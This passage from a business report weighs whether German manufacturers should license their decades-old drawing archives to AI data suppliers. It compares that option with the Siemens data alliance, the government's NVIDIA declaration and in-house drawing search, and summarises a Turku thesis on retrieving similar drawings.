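When the licence ends, the buyer and every lab should delete the scans, the CAD files and the tasks, including the correct solutions stored in the graders. The contract also has to specify whether a lab may keep using models it has already trained. Most labs would probably insist on being allowed to, and the manufacturer should set its price accordingly.

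A buyer may ask the manufacturer to guarantee that it holds all the rights and to pay if anyone sues. No firm can honestly promise this for forty thousand old sheets. The manufacturer could instead guarantee that it made specific checks on a list of drawings, and limit its liability to the fee it receives. Without that limit, one claim from a carmaker could cost more than the whole archive earns.

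Someone may still object after the sale. If Krämer's daughter finds the original order two years later, the manufacturer needs a way to withdraw that one sheet. The contract could give the data supplier ten days to stop selling tasks based on the sheet and to tell the labs to delete their copies. It should also state who pays to replace those tasks.

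## What else German manufacturers can do with their archives

A manufacturer that turns down a data supplier can still pool its data with other firms, join a publicly supported AI project or use the archive itself. Of these options, only in-house use has published measurements, and the most relevant come from a master's thesis covering 1,829 drawings.

### Pooling data with Siemens and other machine builders

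At EMO 2025, a machine-tool trade fair in Hanover, Siemens (2025) announced a data alliance with the machine builders Grob, Trumpf, Chiron, Heller and Renishaw, the engineering group Voith and the machine-tool laboratory of RWTH Aachen University. Grob, Trumpf and Voith are family-owned, so some family manufacturers are willing to share data. But each employs thousands of people, and a smaller firm would have less say in such a group.

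The members exchange "engineering, manufacturing and machine data", which Siemens wants to use for a planned AI model, the Siemens Industrial Foundation Model. Engineering data could include drawings. But Siemens also describes the exchange more narrowly as one of anonymised machine data, including in *Machine manufacturers join forces* (2025). Machine data usually means readings such as motor loads, temperatures and fault codes, so it is unclear whether members share any old drawings.

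One planned use is to write NC programs, the instructions that a computer-controlled machine follows to cut a part. For the flanged bushing, the program would specify a tool, set the lathe's speed and move the tool until the sleeve measured between 26.028 and 26.041 mm. A model could learn to write such programs from examples that pair a part's shape with a program that worked. A manufacturer's recent files may contain thousands of these examples, but its drawings from the 1930s have no matching programs because computer-controlled machines did not exist yet. The alliance also wants to predict breakdowns, adjust machines while they run and save energy, all of which require recent measurements. It therefore has little use for the decades-old material that The General Data Company's founders say they license.

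Siemens did not announce who stores the data, who will own the model or whether members will have to pay to use it. These questions matter to members because Siemens sells automation equipment and software to manufacturers and would profit from a better product.

More than a year later, no results from the alliance, such as a working model or a measured saving, appear to be public. In an October 2026 Fortune article, *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, Forsdick (2026) still wrote that European manufacturers' data "could" provide an edge.

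Pooling has one advantage over selling. Grob, Chiron and Heller compete with one another, but each contributes data to a model that all three may use. If a manufacturer instead sells its archive to an AI lab, rivals that contributed nothing can use the resulting model for the price of a subscription. The alliance plans to admit more companies, including some from outside the machine-tool industry, but has not published terms for joining.

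### What the government's declaration with NVIDIA covers

On 19 October 2026 the German economics and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with NVIDIA, the American maker of AI chips. Its stated aim is to "systematically bring industrial AI into widespread use", as quoted in Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*. According to EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026), the partners want to develop models for physical AI, which operates machines, robots and cars. They also want specialised open models for industry, possibly based on NVIDIA's Nemotron and Cosmos models.

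Neither the German government nor NVIDIA has publicly committed to much. The government plans to involve researchers and companies, including smaller ones, through Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of policymakers, businesses, researchers and trade groups. Hintze's *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* lists NVIDIA's contributions as chips, engineers, software and technical knowledge, but notes that it is still open which of these are contractually binding, who will own the models and how the partners will divide the money.

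Even the amount of money is uncertain. Hintze mentions a sum in the hundreds of millions of euros. The newspaper Handelsblatt reported a similar figure four days before the signing, but for an earlier proposal. According to EconoTimes, the public announcements gave no sum or timetable.

The government wants the models to draw on industrial data and on engineering and manufacturing expertise, but it has not announced any duty to provide data, payment for it or rules on who may see it. An owner who wants to contribute an archive therefore has no offer to compare with a data supplier's contract. The first participants may also be much larger companies. *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), published on the day of the signing, mentions about a dozen expected participants and names Siemens, Audi and the AI company Black Forest Labs.

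An earlier funding programme also favoured large projects. Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* describes a call for industrial AI proposals that closed in January 2026. The call was for a European programme with more than €1 billion in planned funding. A single company's project had to be worth over €50 million, and a joint project generally over €20 million. Twenty family firms applying together would each have had to contribute about €1 million of work to reach the joint threshold.

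Smaller firms may benefit sooner from open models. Hintze reports that SOOFI, a research project with €20 million in federal funding, presented its first language model in August. Briski (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* that organisations can adapt NVIDIA's open models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. Briski works for NVIDIA, which sells the chips for that infrastructure, but a firm can adapt any open model it can run. It could train the model on its own drawings without sending them to anyone.

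### Using the archive inside the firm

The simplest use of an archive is to find a similar part the firm has already made. If a customer asks for a new sleeve, an engineer who finds the drawing of a similar bushing can change two dimensions instead of starting again, and may be able to reuse the tools. But engineers often have to find such a drawing from memory, and they can't search thousands of sheets by hand for every order.

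In the University of Turku thesis *Multimodal Retrieval and Product Structure Proposal from 2D Technical Drawings*, Mehdi (2026) worked with the manufacturer Stera Technologies to develop a search system for technical drawings. The system's 1,829 drawings came from two companies, and Stera supplied the accompanying production records.

Mehdi first tried comparing whole pages, but the software grouped the sheets by the company whose layout they used instead of by type of part. The final version cuts each sheet into its separate views. An existing image model, DINOv2, converts each view into a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists to get one for the whole drawing. It then compares the new drawing's list, a, with the list for each old drawing, b:

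**similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)**

To calculate a · b, the program multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. The program shows the engineer the five old drawings with the highest similarity.

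People judged the results for 32 drawings without knowing which method had produced them. At least one of the five suggestions was relevant for 27 drawings (84%), and the top suggestion was relevant for 69%. With so few drawings, the true top-five rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%.

Finding similar-looking drawings did not help the system predict a new part's production records, such as its components and the work it needed. This may be because parts that look alike can need different work. The bushing looks the same with a press fit as with a loose one, and two steel boxes can have the same outline although one needs welding and the other only bending.

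The text on the drawings was more useful. The system used only this text to predict which of 21 production lines, such as bending, welding or laser cutting, a part would need. It got the complete set right for 60% of the drawings, with a single wrong line counting as a failure. If the 21 yes-or-no decisions were independent, each would have to be right about 97.6% of the time to reach 60%. An engineer would still have to check every plan, but many of the wrong ones would probably need only a small correction.

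A firm may gain more from tidying its records than from buying more advanced AI. When Mehdi had the model predict Stera's free-text descriptions of the work, it got 36% of the sets right. The same model got 60% right when it could choose from the company's 21 standard categories.

An old German archive would be harder to search. Mehdi's program took text and lines directly from digital PDF files, but a scanned sheet is only an image, so other software would first have to read the lettering. Old handwriting and outdated material names would cause more errors.

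The same search could help with quotes. To price a job, a firm needs to know which operations it requires and how long each one takes. Stera's records include set-up and running times, so an engineer who finds a similar part can start from those. The time a job took on a lathe in 1983 may still be roughly right if the firm has kept the machine, though the price in marks is of little use today. Mehdi did not report how much time the system saved or whether it made quotes more accurate.

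The savings would depend mainly on how many new drawings a firm receives. If it gets 1,000 a year, the search finds something useful for 84% of them, and each success saves an engineer 20 minutes, the firm would save 280 hours a year, or €16,800 at €60 an hour. The lowest payment that micro1 advertises for a company's records is $100,000, or about €89,000. The search would take more than five years to save that much, even before subtracting the cost of scanning and software. A firm with only 100 new drawings a year would save €1,680 and would probably do better to sell.

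Larger savings may come from current production data. Siemens estimates that simulations could save its Erlangen factory up to 85% of the engineering work before a new circuit board goes into production, EconoTimes reports. These savings would not depend on old drawings.

### Whether to sell

The options differ mainly in who can use the result and what the manufacturer gets for its data.

| Option | Who can use the result | What the manufacturer gets | Public results by December 2026 |
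|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to a data supplier | Anyone with access to the lab's model | A fee or a share of sales | Sales of other company records, but no confirmed sale of a German drawing archive |
| Siemens alliance | Siemens and presumably the members | Probably access to the model | None known |
| Models under the NVIDIA declaration | Potentially anyone, if the models are open | Unknown | None known |
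| In-house search | The manufacturer | Less work for its engineers | Mehdi's test |

A manufacturer can combine some of these options. For example, it can sell a non-exclusive licence to its archive and still search the archive.

Selling makes most sense for an owner who has no other plans for the archive, such as one about to retire without a successor. That owner has little use for a better search system and no reason to worry about future rivals. Selling the drawings could bring in some money before the firm closes, but the firm would still be bound by its promises to customers.

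Other owners may want to use their archives but have nobody to do the work. Many smaller German firms lag behind in digital technology, partly because they fear losing control of their data, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Deal mit Nvidia*. If they sell, someone still has to check the rights and explain old records to the buyer. But the data supplier has to digitise the drawings anyway, and the contract could require it to give the manufacturer a copy of the scans and extracted data, which the manufacturer could use for its own search system. The earlier example of 1,000 tasks assumed a cost of $50 a sheet, so a digital copy of 1,000 sheets would be worth $50,000.

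Sellers can also argue that old designs no longer give them an advantage, which is often true of discontinued products. Age alone is a poor guide, though, because old problems can persist. Nail makers still form heads by striking wire, so a 1955 note about wire that was too hard may describe a problem a competitor has today. The owner should ask whether the firm still benefits from knowing something its competitors don't.

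The main objection is that a model trained on the archive will also help those competitors. The seller can use the model too, but it already has the knowledge in its own records, so it gains the least from the model's training on them. A new competitor without ninety years of experience would gain much more.

The best argument for selling is that one archive probably makes little difference to a general AI model. If another manufacturer sells similar records, the model will improve anyway, and the firm that refused will have lost the fee. This argument is convincing for ordinary drawings of standard parts, but much weaker for an unusual process that only one firm has mastered, because refusing to sell then keeps the knowledge from competitors.

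At the Berlin investment summit on 19 October, Chancellor Merz told the Mittelstand, "Please open your doors for AI to make use of your data." He also called this data "a real advantage for Germany" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*). Merz was asking companies to use AI, not advising them to license their drawings to an American lab. If the data is an advantage because other countries do not have it, selling it abroad could weaken that advantage.

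NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned against giving knowledge and value away to other countries, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Wirtschaftspolitik* (2026), a report from the day of the signing. But Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, wants companies to make their "unique data treasure" available for generative AI. Both have a commercial interest in their advice. NVIDIA sells the chips that German firms would need to train their own models, and Busch was promoting an alliance led by Siemens.

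Being paid only once is another reason to hesitate. Spread over ten years, €89,000 would pay for only about 150 hours of engineering time a year at €60 an hour, while a lab could keep using what its model had learned. A manufacturer could instead ask for a smaller fixed fee plus a share of the data supplier's sales, so it would still earn the fee if no lab bought the tasks.

Selling is also hard to reverse, because the owner cannot get the knowledge back from a trained model. An owner who refuses this year can still sell next year. Contributing data to the Siemens alliance carries a similar risk to selling, but in-house use doesn't, as long as the firm keeps the model and the files to itself.

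Waiting is also risky, because if models keep getting better at reading drawings, there may be no buyer for ordinary ones by the time an owner is ready to sell.

An owner who is unsure could therefore start with the records that would do the least harm in a competitor's hands. The founders' nail maker, for example, could license fault reports from machines it scrapped decades ago, after checking that they contain nothing it still relies on, and withhold the settings of its current machines. If the data supplier wanted more records, the owner could negotiate the next licence knowing what the first batch had earned.
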